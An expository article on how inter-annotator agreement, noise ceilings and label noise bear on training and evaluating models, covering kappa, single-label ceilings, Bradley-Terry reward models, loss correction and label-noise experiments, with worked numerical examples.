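# What Training Signal Remains Once Models Exceed Their Annotators' Agreement

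## What do annotator agreement and a noise ceiling measure?

Developers train language models partly on human judgments and also use human judgments to evaluate them. These judgments come from annotators (also called labelers or raters), who often disagree. Inter-annotator agreement is how often two randomly chosen annotators give the same item the same label. A noise ceiling is an estimate, based on annotators' disagreement, of the best score any model could get against the labels.

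In *Lecture 8* of a course on training models from human feedback, Lambert compares two answers to a question about the capital of France. One is just "Paris." The other adds that the city has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower. The annotator in the example prefers the longer answer. Suppose a second annotator picks the short one, because someone who asks for a capital wants only the name. This kind of disagreement is ordinary. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), which categorizes the causes of disagreement in two preference datasets, includes taste in length, along with format, vague prompts and refusals. Neither annotator has made a factual error, but the developer now has opposite labels for the same pair and has to train a model on both.

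### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, work through a case in which two annotators sort 100 utterances from dialogues into statements and requests for information:

| | A: statement | A: request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: statement | 20 | 20 | 40 |
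| B: request | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 50 = 70 utterances, so raw agreement is 0.70. Some of that is luck. Annotator A says "statement" 30% of the time and B says it 40% of the time, so if both ignored the utterances and kept to those habits, they would still coincide on 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54 of them. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, takes this out. With P_o for observed agreement and P_e for the agreement expected by chance,

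κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e) = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.35.

The two annotators' agreement is about a third of the way from chance to perfect. Correcting for chance matters most when one label is very common. If each annotator labels 95% of utterances as statements, they would agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so raw agreement of 90% is slightly below what chance would produce.

When annotators pick the better of two outputs, chance agreement is usually near one half, so a respectable-looking percentage can become a low score once corrected for chance. In *IsoVRBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge generated video, mean pairwise agreement over 240 human comparisons was 59.4%, but Fleiss' kappa (similar to Cohen's, but for more than two annotators) was only 0.18. Krippendorff's alpha, the other common coefficient, is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement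 expected by chance. It can be used with any number of annotators, with missing labels, and with scales on which some disagreements are worse than others.

Ranges of kappa have conventional names, such as "moderate" and "substantial", though *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) notes that no thresholds are universally accepted. A more practical mistake is to compare kappa directly with a model's accuracy, which is a raw rate. A model with an accuracy of 0.70 seems twice as good as the annotators when compared with their kappa of 0.35 above, but it has only equaled their raw agreement.

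People also disagree with themselves. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) asked 16 crowdworkers to label 50 items in each of four language tasks, then asked them again two weeks later so that they would be less likely to answer from memory. The workers repeated their own label 74.2% of the time and matched another worker's label 66.7% of the time. Both numbers are probably lower than an ordinary dataset would give, because the items came from those on which earlier annotators had disagreed, and 16 people is a small sample. If disagreement came only from stable differences between people, everyone would repeat their own label every time. These workers agreed with themselves not much more often than with each other, which suggests that a good deal of the variation was within each person, due to wavering, inattention, or items that could go either way. Researchers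 rarely measure this self-consistency. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 relevant ones that report it.

### Reliable labels and correct labels

All these measures concern reliability, meaning how consistently annotators apply a labeling scheme. They do not measure validity, which is whether the labels capture what they are supposed to. Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as a precondition for showing validity, since inconsistent annotators cannot all be right. But they warn that reliability does not prove validity, because two witnesses who share a prejudice can agree on something false. James adds that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement by themselves.

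Annotators' errors can be random or shared. Random error varies from one annotator or occasion to the next, and averaging over many labels removes it. Shared error is a mistake that most annotators make in the same direction, so averaging doesn't remove it. Low agreement can be a sign of random error, but shared error raises agreement.

It also follows that "matching human labels" can mean several things, because a model could aim at any of three targets.

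One possible target is the label that a single annotator gives. No model can predict this label every time when annotators disagree. If 70% of the annotator pool (the group the annotators are drawn from) would prefer the longer Paris answer, a model predicting a new annotator's choice does best by always picking the longer answer, and it is right 70% of the time. The single-label ceiling is this best possible rate averaged over all items.

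Another target is the modal label, which most of the pool would give if everyone answered. No such limit applies here in principle, since each item has one modal label (ties aside) and a model could get them all right. The same model scores very differently against the two targets. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and an AI judge graded the same 168 images. On a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, the judge scored between 0.53 and 0.58 against each person and 0.729 against their majority. Pairs of people averaged 0.531. Similarly, in *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models rate scientific figures, two human raters land within one point of each other 71.5% of the time, while an AI system lands within one point of the mean human rating 93.4% of the time. The paper warns that these are different quantities, and that closeness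 to the mean doesn't prove superhuman skill on its least stable dimension, figure captions.

The last target is the true label, the answer that is correct by some standard independent of the annotators. A sum or a medical diagnosis has a true label even if nobody knows it yet, but there may not be one for which of two poems is better.

It is tempting to estimate the distance to the true label from agreement alone, and *TripScore* (2025), a paper on grading AI-written travel plans, does this. It assumes that each annotator gives the true one of K possible labels with probability r, independently of the others, and that errors spread evenly over the remaining labels. Two annotators then agree either because both are right or because both made the same error:

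agreement = r² + (1 − r)² / (K − 1).

With three possible labels and an observed agreement of 0.717, r, the probability that an annotator picks the true label, is about 0.839. *TripScore* calls this the human reliability ceiling. Correcting for annotator error raises the model's 60.3% agreement with people to an estimated 68.9% agreement with the true labels. Under the same assumptions, three annotators should all agree about 59% of the time, which matches the observed rate.

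The algebra is correct, but the "true" label in it is only the answer that the labels cluster around, because the calculation uses no outside standard. If most annotators overrated the same kind of itinerary, r would be just as high and the check would still pass. Agreement data can therefore show how far individuals stray from their common answer, but not how far that answer is from the correct one.

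### From labels to rewards

In ordinary supervised training, the model reads an item and assigns a probability to each possible label. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the dataset's label more probable, usually by minimizing the negative logarithm of that label's probability. Whoever builds the dataset therefore chooses the target. Keeping each person's label trains the model toward individual annotators, while taking a majority vote trains it toward an estimate of the most common label. The dataset builder can use the true label as the target only if someone knows it.

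For some tasks somebody does. Lambert contrasts mathematics problems and code with passing tests, where a notion of correctness exists, with questions like which explanation is clearer. For the latter, developers turn to preferences, partly because people can often say which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It goes roughly like this:

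1. A language model writes two or more answers to a prompt, and annotators pick the better one.
2. The developer trains a reward model on these comparisons. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward.
3. A further round of training adjusts the model that writes the answers, which in this setting is the policy, so that its answers earn higher rewards.

Annotators give choices, while the reward model has to give numbers. The bridge is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It makes the probability of preferring answer A to answer B, for a prompt x, depend only on the difference between their rewards:

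P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and two points give 88%. Training fits the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

If the two annotators' opposing votes on the Paris answers are the only votes on that pair, and nothing learned from other pairs interferes, the best fit is a difference of zero, meaning the reward model scores the answers equally. If three annotators out of five prefer the longer answer, the best fit is a lead of ln(3/2), or about 0.41. Developers do train on contradictory records like these. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had panels of five professional designers compare AI-generated graphic designs, then trained a scoring model on every designer's choice, including conflicting ones,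 with extra weight on pairs where the panel mostly agreed. The difference in reward doesn't show the reason for a near-tie, so two answers that everybody finds about equally good can end up with the same difference as two that split people into firm camps.

A reward model is usually graded by its accuracy on comparisons it did not see in training. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines this accuracy as the share of pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher reward, with half credit for equal rewards. The theoretical maximum is one, but when each "chosen" answer is one person's choice, the single-label ceiling applies and the highest expected accuracy is lower.

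Benchmark accuracy, which Lambert calls "a proxy for a proxy", is also a weak guide to how well a reward model will work in RLHF. During RLHF, the reward model scores the policy's current outputs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that these can differ a lot from the pairs in a benchmark, in which case the measured accuracy may mislead.

### The belief that agreement caps performance

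Many researchers have held that a model cannot do better than inter-annotator agreement, but Boguslav and Cohen (2017) could not find a source that establishes this, and neither could a professional literature search service. The intuition is that if people agree on only 75% of cases, a machine cannot be right about more. Their paper, *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, collects six statements of the idea, several from prominent researchers. An early one is in *Estimating Upper and Lower Bounds on the Performance of Word-Sense Disambiguation Programs* (Gale, Church and Yarowsky, 1992), which is about software that decides which meaning an ambiguous word has in a text.

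The six statements do not all make the same claim. Gale and colleagues, and later Resnik and Lin, wrote that improvements past some point become hard to see when the judgments used for scoring are unreliable, which is a limit on measurement. Ormandjieva, Hussain and Kosseim wrote of an upper bound on the accuracy of any classifier, which is a limit on the model itself. The claim about measurement is much weaker, but it is easily confused with the claim about models. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, suspect that some writers who say "ceiling" mean only that low agreement tends to go with low model scores, but from their reading of the literature, they think most mean a strict limit.

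The belief has had practical effects. Richie and colleagues describe how the makers of SimLex-999, a 2015 test of whether models can judge word similarity, collected new human ratings partly because models had reached the "agreement ceiling" on older tests, and there seemed to be nothing more to learn from those tests. They also found the claim in university lectures and in slides by the textbook authors Jurafsky and Martin. *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026) still describes its human annotations as a "clear upper bound on achievable performance". In *TASTE*, an average of 74.1% of the designers on a panel sided with its majority. Zhu and colleagues treat that figure as the ceiling for one human rater and consider any model accuracy above 78% suspect, most likely a sign of leaked test data or faulty labels. James, by contrast, describes the belief as a long-held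 assumption that AI evaluators now challenge.

If agreement between annotators were a hard limit, a model that matched people's labels as often as people match each other would have learned all they could teach. Otherwise, training can continue past that point, with more labels from the same people and a reward model trained on their choices. What is the model still learning then, and what is it being rewarded for?

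## Can a model agree with people more than they agree with each other?

A model can agree with people more than they agree with each other. In the Paris example, the model that always picks the longer answer matches a random annotator 70% of the time. Two random annotators agree 58% of the time, since both prefer the longer answer with probability 0.7² = 0.49 and both prefer the shorter one with probability 0.3² = 0.09. The model agrees more often because it never gives the minority answer, which a random annotator gives 30% of the time.

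### The ceiling for two possible labels

The same arithmetic works for a whole dataset. Let h(x) be the share of the pool that would label item x positive. Two annotators agree on x with probability h² + (1 − h)². A model has to commit to one label, and its best choice is the more common one, which matches a random annotator with probability max(h, 1 − h). Averaging over items gives

agreement: a = mean of [h² + (1 − h)²]

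single-label ceiling: c = mean of max(h, 1 − h).

The ceiling is never lower than agreement. Agreement is h² + (1 − h)², or h × h + (1 − h) × (1 − h), which is a weighted average of h and 1 − h, and an average can't exceed the larger of the numbers in it. The argument also works for more than two labels, where the ceiling is the average share of the pool that gives the most common label. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) defines the ceiling this way for emotions in text.

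Agreement doesn't fix the ceiling, but it does confine it to a range. Let d = |2h − 1|, which runs from 0 when the pool splits evenly on an item to 1 when it is unanimous. Substituting,

a = (1 + mean of d²) / 2 and c = (1 + mean of d) / 2.

Since d is between 0 and 1, d² is never larger than d, and this gives c ≥ a again. In the other direction, the mean of d can't exceed the square root of the mean of d², and the mean of d² is 2a − 1. So

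a ≤ c ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

Two pools of annotators can have the same agreement rate, 0.73, but different ceilings on how often a model can match them. If a pool is unanimous on 46% of items and evenly split on the other 54%, a model can match everyone on the first group and half of the annotators on the second, for a total of 0.46 + 0.27 = 0.73, which is no higher than the annotators' agreement with each other. If a pool instead splits about 84 to 16 on every item, agreement is still 0.73, but a model that always gives the majority answer can reach about 0.84.

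| Agreement | Ceiling if items are unanimous or coin flips | Ceiling if all items are equally noisy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Most datasets probably fall between the two columns, with some obvious items, some impossible ones and many in between. The columns differ by at most 12.5 points. *TripScore*'s "human reliability ceiling" belongs in the right-hand column because its formula gives annotators the same chance of being correct on every itinerary. If some itineraries are harder to grade than others, the single-label ceiling is below the reported 0.839.

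The derivation assumes a large pool of annotators. If the same two people supply both the agreement figure and all the test labels, a model could match both when they agree and one when they disagree. Its average agreement with them would then be (1 + a) / 2, or 0.865 in the example, which is slightly above the top of the range.

### Scores below, between and above

A model that scores 0.65 against annotators who agree with each other at 0.73 is a worse substitute for a random annotator than another annotator would be. It usually misses something people notice. James cites a comparison in which language models often matched human reliability on structured tasks but did worse on nuanced or emotional judgments.

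A score equal to agreement is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned only part of what the labels contain, or it may have learned all of it and also reproduce the annotators' noise. For example, a model that has learned h(x) perfectly but answers at random in the same proportions, picking the longer Paris answer 70% of the time, behaves like one more annotator and scores exactly a. So does a model that copies the label of the most similar training example, if the dataset is dense enough, because that label is also a single annotator's draw. Either model's score would rise to the ceiling if it always gave the more common label instead.

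A model that scores between agreement and the ceiling gives the pool's most common label more reliably than a single annotator does. Training can produce such a model even from single noisy labels, because random errors in different directions tend to cancel. The model doesn't need any information the pool lacks, and a vote among enough annotators would score just as well. The model's label also doesn't need to be correct. If 84% of the pool makes the same mistake on an item, a model that repeats the mistake scores 0.84 on that item.

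A model that sees only the item can't consistently score above the ceiling if the test labels come from fresh random annotators. It can do so by luck on a small test set, and Inoshita treats any excess beyond the margin of error as a warning sign. One possible cause is leakage, meaning that the test labels were in the training data. A model that has memorized one annotator's recorded answers can match all of them, including the mistakes.

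Another possible cause is information about who is labeling. Suppose half the pool always prefers short answers and the other half always prefers long ones. A model that sees only the answers will match a random annotator half the time, while one that also gets the annotator's identity can match everybody. The second model can legitimately exceed the pool's ceiling because it predicts a particular person's labels. Researchers build such models on purpose and call them perspectivist. They seem to work worst for people who differ most from the rest. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026), each standard deviation of extra disagreement with other annotators raised the model's normalized squared error on that person by a little over 0.02 on average. The number of labels a person supplied mattered much less, which surprised the researchers.

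The ceiling can also be estimated from the wrong labels. In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) estimated the lowest possible error on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They regrouped the categories into two classes in four ways and used a second set of labels for the test images, from about 50 people per image. The Vision Transformer, an image classifier, had a lower error than the supposed minimum in all four versions. The researchers first suspected overfitting to the test set, so they tried two other test sets, one without near-duplicates of training images and one made of new photographs. The classifier's error rose but stayed below the estimated minimum.

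The way people had produced the labels explained most of it. For the original dataset, researchers had searched the web for each category and asked people to remove images that didn't belong. The 50 later labelers had to choose among ten categories after seeing only a tiny, blurry version, so they disagreed more. When Ishida and colleagues scored the classifier against labels drawn from the later group, its error was level with or slightly above the estimated minimum. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) warns that putting such label shares straight into the formula can make the estimated minimum error unreasonably high.

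### The ceiling is hard to estimate

Two labels per item are enough to estimate agreement. Estimating the ceiling takes more, because it depends on how unevenly the annotator pool splits on each item. Averaging the largest observed share of labels on each item gives an estimate that is biased upward. If three annotators choose between two labels by flipping coins, they all match a quarter of the time and otherwise split two to one, so the largest share averages ¼ × 1 + ¾ × ⅔ = 0.75, even though the correct ceiling is 0.5.

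The same bias inflates the 74.1% ceiling in *TASTE*, since a panel of five designers flipping coins would still reach 68.8%. The designers' real single-label ceiling is probably lower, perhaps by several points.

Ishida and colleagues prove that the bias shrinks as the number of labels per item grows. They also show that it disappears if we know which label is more common in the pool for each item, though often nobody knows this. With few labels, the uncertainty can be large enough to change the conclusion. Inoshita studied GoEmotions, a dataset of short texts with about 3.4 annotators each. With the emotions grouped into seven categories, two standard estimators put the lowest achievable error at 0.258 and 0.391. A widely used classifier had an error of 0.388, so it could improve by 13 percentage points according to the first estimate, but not at all according to the second. Inoshita firmly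 concludes only that at least about a third of the classifier's error comes from disagreement that no model could remove.

### Evidence that models pass agreement

Boguslav and Cohen looked for the origin of the upper-bound claim and for systems that had already scored higher than their annotators' agreement. They found 20 such systems in six papers. The tasks included recognizing medical terms in clinical notes, detecting lies in trial testimony, and spotting misplaced stress when French speakers pronounce German words. The median agreement between annotators was 0.75, and the median system score was 0.836.

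These cases show that published scores do exceed agreement, but some are not clean tests. Most of the systems are scored with F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's positive labels that are right) with recall (the share of all positives it finds), while agreement is often measured with a kappa. Boguslav and Cohen point out that the two coincide when chance agreement is near zero, as it is when annotators mark phrases in a long text. When annotators choose between two labels, kappa is usually lower than F1, so comparing the two favors the system.

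In a task on building patient timelines, an adjudicator settled the final test labels, so the ceiling for labels from a single annotator doesn't apply. Even a simple vote raises that ceiling. If the pool splits 84 to 16 on every item, the majority of three annotators gives the modal label 93% of the time, so a model can score 0.93 against the majority, compared with 0.84 against a single annotator. A few of the timeline systems did pass a harder test by scoring above the agreement between the annotators and the adjudicator.

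Boguslav and Cohen argue that the 20 results aren't noise, because agreement and system scores rise and fall together (a rank correlation of 0.81). This correlation is weak support, since difficult tasks would lower both numbers even if each system score exceeded agreement by luck.

Richie and colleagues avoided these problems by simulating everything and using the same measure on both sides. Each item in their first experiment is a single number x, drawn from a standard normal distribution. Two simulated annotators label it positive with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), so they are nearly certain about extreme items and close to guessing near zero. The procedure was:

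1. Both annotators label the same 100 test items, which gives their agreement.
2. Each labels a different half of 1,000 training items.
3. A logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, learns from the combined training labels.
4. The model labels the test items, and its score is its average match with the two annotators.

Over 100 runs, the model's average F1 against the annotators was 0.67 (kappa about 0.35), while the annotators scored 0.58 against each other (kappa about 0.16). These results match the formulas above almost exactly. With these label probabilities, two annotators should agree on 59% of items (kappa 0.17), and the ceiling is about 67.5% (kappa 0.35). The model almost reached that ceiling after training on a thousand noisy labels.

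The two annotators in this experiment follow the same rule, so their labels could equally come from one person labeling the test items twice. A model can therefore also match a person's answers more often than that person repeats them.

A second experiment tested less favorable conditions. The annotators could have different thresholds for a positive label, be more or less consistent, and use a second cue that the model never saw. The model either always gave its most probable label or answered with some randomness, as the annotators did. There were 54 combinations of these conditions, with 400 runs each. In 46 of them, the model agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other.

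Different thresholds widened the model's lead. If one annotator is strict and the other lenient, the model learns a threshold in between, which is closer to each of them than they are to each other. In all eight combinations where the model fell short, the second cue was hidden from it, and in seven of them its answers also included randomness. In the eighth, the annotators were very consistent and shared a threshold, and the hidden cue carried half as much weight as the visible one. This fits the arithmetic, because such annotators leave little noise for a model to improve on, and the hidden cue gives them information the model lacks.

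Richie and colleagues concede that the result may seem obvious. They suspect the belief in a hard limit lasted partly because models long lacked much of what annotators use when they read a text. Most models scored below the level of agreement between annotators, so that agreement seemed to be what limited their scores.

### A model of a judge can beat the judge

Decades earlier, psychologists found a related effect using an outside standard instead of other people's labels. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used ratings from 29 clinical psychologists. Each had judged 861 psychiatric patients as more psychotic or more neurotic, based on the patients' scores on the 11 scales of a personality test. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula to predict that person's ratings from the 11 scores, without using the patients' diagnoses.

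Goldberg then compared both with the diagnoses. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated with them at 0.28, and the typical formula's predictions at 0.31. 86% of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. When Goldberg fitted the formulas on only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they still did better than the psychologists 72% of the time.

A formula gives the same answer whenever it gets the same scores, while a psychologist may be tired or distracted. On the other hand, a linear formula loses any valid judgment that depends on how the scores combine in more complicated ways. Goldberg wrote the net gain in correlation as

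gain = G × R_e × (1 − R_s) − C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²).

Here R_s is how well the formula reproduces the psychologist's ratings, and R_e is how well the best linear formula predicts the diagnoses. G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, and C is the correlation between what they leave unexplained. The first term is the gain from consistency, and the second is the loss from simplification. With the averages for the whole sample, the gain is about 0.07 and the loss about 0.05, so the improvement was small.

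Averaging improved accuracy more than modeling did. The mean rating of all 29 psychologists correlated at 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a formula fitted to that mean reached only 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the random error, so the formula had little left to remove.

Removing noise may explain only part of the formulas' advantage. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reported that linear models with random weights did better than real judges, as long as each weight had the right sign. Some of the advantage may therefore come from adding up relevant scores, which works well almost regardless of the weights, and little of it from any one psychologist's strategy.

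Goldberg also quotes a 1965 warning by Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share misconceptions about which information matters, a model of them will give that information the same wrong weight. In an early example from 1917, experts who rated 500 ears of corn largely agreed with one another. A formula fitted to their ratings followed them closely but had only a small correlation with the actual yield, because it kept the experts' shared error while removing their random error.

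Goldberg could check this because the diagnoses were on file. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) addresses the harder case in which nobody can observe the true labels.

### The ceiling for ratings

Many evaluations collect human ratings on a scale, such as 1 to 5, and report the correlation between a model's scores and a panel's average ratings. This correlation also has a ceiling, which depends on the panel's reliability, R. R is the expected correlation between the average ratings of two separate panels of the same size from the same pool.

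Call the rating that the whole pool would give an item on average T, and the average from one panel Y. Y is T plus noise that has nothing to do with T, so the covariance of T and Y is just the variance of T. A perfect model, which outputs T, therefore has a correlation with the panel of

Var(T) / √(Var(T) × Var(Y)) = √(Var(T) / Var(Y)).

Two panels share T but have separate noise, so their correlation is Var(T) / Var(Y), which is R. The ceiling for a model's correlation with either panel is √R. This is higher than R whenever R is between 0 and 1, because a perfect model doesn't add noise to the comparison as a second panel does. If two single raters correlate at 0.36, for example, a perfect model would correlate at 0.6 with either of them.

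*Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) adapts the formula to datasets in which some items have more ratings or more disagreement than others. To test it, Cumlin split the raters of four datasets into halves, estimated R from one half, and compared the estimate with the observed correlation between the halves. For speech quality, the estimate was 0.798 and the observed correlation was 0.801. For films, they were 0.734 and 0.728. The worst match was on another speech dataset, at 0.258 and 0.297.

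Cumlin then used the ceiling to examine a model that predicts how good recordings sound. Across all recordings, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.873 with listeners' ratings, and the ceiling was 0.954. On recordings with short bursts of distortion, the model's correlation dropped to 0.392, but the ceiling fell only to 0.701. Noisy ratings explain part of the model's drop, and errors by the model explain much of the rest.

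More raters raise the ceiling. If single ratings have reliability R₁, the average of k ratings has

R_k = k × R₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × R₁).

In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe streets looked in photographs, and the ceiling on a model's correlation with those ratings was 0.366 with one rating per image, 0.780 with ten and 0.870 with twenty. In *SCRIBE* (2026), a paper on representing meaning, averages of eight ratings had reliabilities between 0.72 and 0.84, which put the ceiling at about 0.85 to 0.92. A correlation of 0.36 would be almost at the ceiling for single street ratings but far below it for *SCRIBE*'s averages.

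Studies also commonly report how well one rater correlates with the average of the others. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) gives both this correlation and the square-root ceiling. They play the same roles for ratings as agreement and the single-label ceiling do for labels. A model that scores between them follows the panel better than a typical member does, but can still learn from it.

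Like the ceiling for labels, √R is specific to one pool of raters. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared two panels that had rated the same 1,600 machine-written summaries. The ceilings were 0.85 to 0.98 for the three experts, depending on which quality they were rating, and about 0.91 for the five crowdworkers. (The experts had seen each other's first-round scores before giving their final ones, which may have raised their ceilings.) A language model judge's ratings correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings and at most 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. Making the judge 64 times larger didn't improve its correlation with the crowdworkers, and the experts' average rating predicted the crowdworkers' ratings just as badly.

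Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at more than 0.6 with the average of the other four, so they weren't answering at random. But their ratings depended on the article being summarized and hardly at all on which system wrote the summary. A model could reach the ceiling set by the crowdworkers' agreement and still be useless for finding out which system writes better summaries.

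## What does training extract from noisy labels?

Suppose again that 70% of the annotator pool prefers the longer Paris answer, and let p be the probability a model gives to that choice. The usual training loss, the negative logarithm of the recorded label's probability, is called cross-entropy. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, show that a label affects the gradient of this loss, and so the change in the weights, only through the difference between prediction and label. A vote for the longer answer therefore pushes p up with a strength of 1 − p, and a vote for the shorter one pushes it down with a strength of p. The average push is

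0.7 × (1 − p) − 0.3 × p = 0.7 − p.

When 70% of annotators prefer the longer answer, training moves p, the model's predicted probability that an annotator prefers it, toward 0.7. The expected gradient raises p when it is below 0.7, lowers it when it is above, and is zero at 0.7.

A model whose answers have reached the single-label ceiling can therefore still learn from labels how divided people are. With p at 0.55, it already picks the longer answer every time and matches 70% of annotators, but the average push is still 0.15.

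At p = 0.7, seven votes in ten still push up with a strength of 0.3, and the other three push down with a strength of 0.7. These pushes cancel over many votes but not over a few. The average push from n votes typically differs from zero by √(0.21/n), or about 0.14 for ten votes and 0.014 for a thousand. From here on, the weights move only because of which annotators happened to label which items. The model can still reduce its training loss by memorizing those chance outcomes. At p = 0.7 the average loss on this pair is 0.61, but if the dataset has only one vote on the pair, a model that memorizes that vote can bring the loss close to zero.

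### Random flips weaken the signal

Under symmetric noise, each item has a true label, and each annotator independently gets it wrong with the same probability e on every item. A model that would learn a probability q from clean labels learns e + (1 − 2e)q from noisy ones. The noise multiplies the probability's distance from one half by 1 − 2e, but the same answer remains more probable as long as e is below one half.

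Error rates change in the same way. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) shows that symmetric noise only rescales and shifts the error rate, which becomes e + (1 − 2e) × the true error rate, where e is the probability that a label is flipped. With e = 0.16, models with true error rates of 10% and 20% appear to have error rates of 22.8% and 29.6%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 6.8, but the better model still has the lower measured error rate.

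A weaker signal takes more labels to detect. At a flip rate of e = 0.16, the signal is 0.68 times as strong. Averaging n labels reduces random variation by a factor of √n, so the same precision takes roughly 1/0.68², or 2.2, times as many labels. The table applies this rule to other flip rates. Its agreement column assumes that every item has a clear true label.

| Flip rate | Agreement between annotators | Remaining signal | Labels needed |
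|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 1.6 times |
| 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 2.2 times |
| 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 6.3 times |
| 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 25 times |
| 0.45 | 0.505 | 0.10 | 100 times |

Under these assumptions, the last column equals 1 / (2a − 1), where a is agreement. When chance agreement is one half, 2a − 1 is also Cohen's kappa, so 100 noisy labels with a kappa of 0.46 are about as useful as 46 clean ones.

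Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, prove a similar result for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. For a simplified policy with d parameters and n comparisons, they bound the error by a multiple of √(d/n) / (1 − 2e), so the number of comparisons needed for a given error again grows with 1 / (1 − 2e)².

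With more than two possible labels, training can tolerate even more noise. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove that with enough data, certain networks reach the best possible accuracy whenever the noise rate is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of labels. Below this limit, which is 90% for ten labels, the correct label is still more common than any single wrong one.

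### Correcting the loss

Annotators may also make one kind of mistake more than another. Suppose content moderators miss 40% of toxic comments but never flag a harmless one. The error rate then depends on the true label, which makes this class-dependent noise. In 2013, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, worked out its effect for two labels. Let ρ₊ be the rate at which annotators mislabel positives and ρ₋ the rate for negatives. A classifier that fits the noisy labels perfectly calls an item positive only if its true probability of being positive exceeds

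(1/2 − ρ₋) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋).

For the moderators this is 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83. The classifier gets clear cases right, but it passes every comment that has a 70% chance of being toxic, and more labels from the same moderators don't change that.

Natarajan and colleagues fix this by changing the loss. If ℓ(y) is the ordinary loss for a recorded label y, and −y is the opposite label, the corrected loss is

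[(1 − ρ₋y) × ℓ(y) − ρy × ℓ(−y)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋),

where ρy is the error rate for items whose true label is y, and ρ₋y is the rate for the opposite label. With symmetric flips at 0.16, this is 1.235 times the loss on the recorded label minus 0.235 times the loss on the opposite one. Averaged over the 84% of labels that are right and the 16% that are wrong, the terms for the wrong answer cancel, leaving exactly the loss that clean labels would have given.

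The correction removes the bias but doesn't restore the lost information. Dividing by a number below one magnifies random variation, so the developer still needs the extra labels. The theory assumes the error rates are known. In their experiments, however, Natarajan and colleagues chose the rates by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that worked best on held-out data. On an artificial dataset with 40% of the labels corrupted, their methods were more than 88% accurate.

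Chowdhury and colleagues apply the same correction to DPO and compare it with label smoothing, a common alternative that adds some of the loss on the opposite label instead of subtracting it. If one answer is always better and 16% of votes are mistakes, ordinary training settles at 84% confidence and smoothing at 73%, while the corrected loss pushes confidence toward 100%. In their experiments on film reviews and assistant dialogues, the corrected loss performed better than smoothing when labels were noisy. But it treats every minority vote as a mistake. If those votes reflect different tastes, the correction makes the model certain about something on which people differ.

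### Networks memorize noise and also tolerate it

Two well-known experiments on neural networks seem to contradict each other. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels of CIFAR-10 with random ones, so the labels had no relation to the images. An Inception image classifier still fitted every training label, though they had expected training to fail or slow down a lot. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing would give with ten categories, compared with 85.75% after training on true labels. A larger version fitted 95.2% of a million random labels spread over 1,000 categories. When they randomized only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the share randomized.

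In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept a fixed set of correct labels and added random ones. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network recognized 91% of test digits after training with 100 random labels for every correct one. Some random labels are right by luck, so about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, compared with the 10.1 expected if all were random. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 85% with ten random labels for every correct one.

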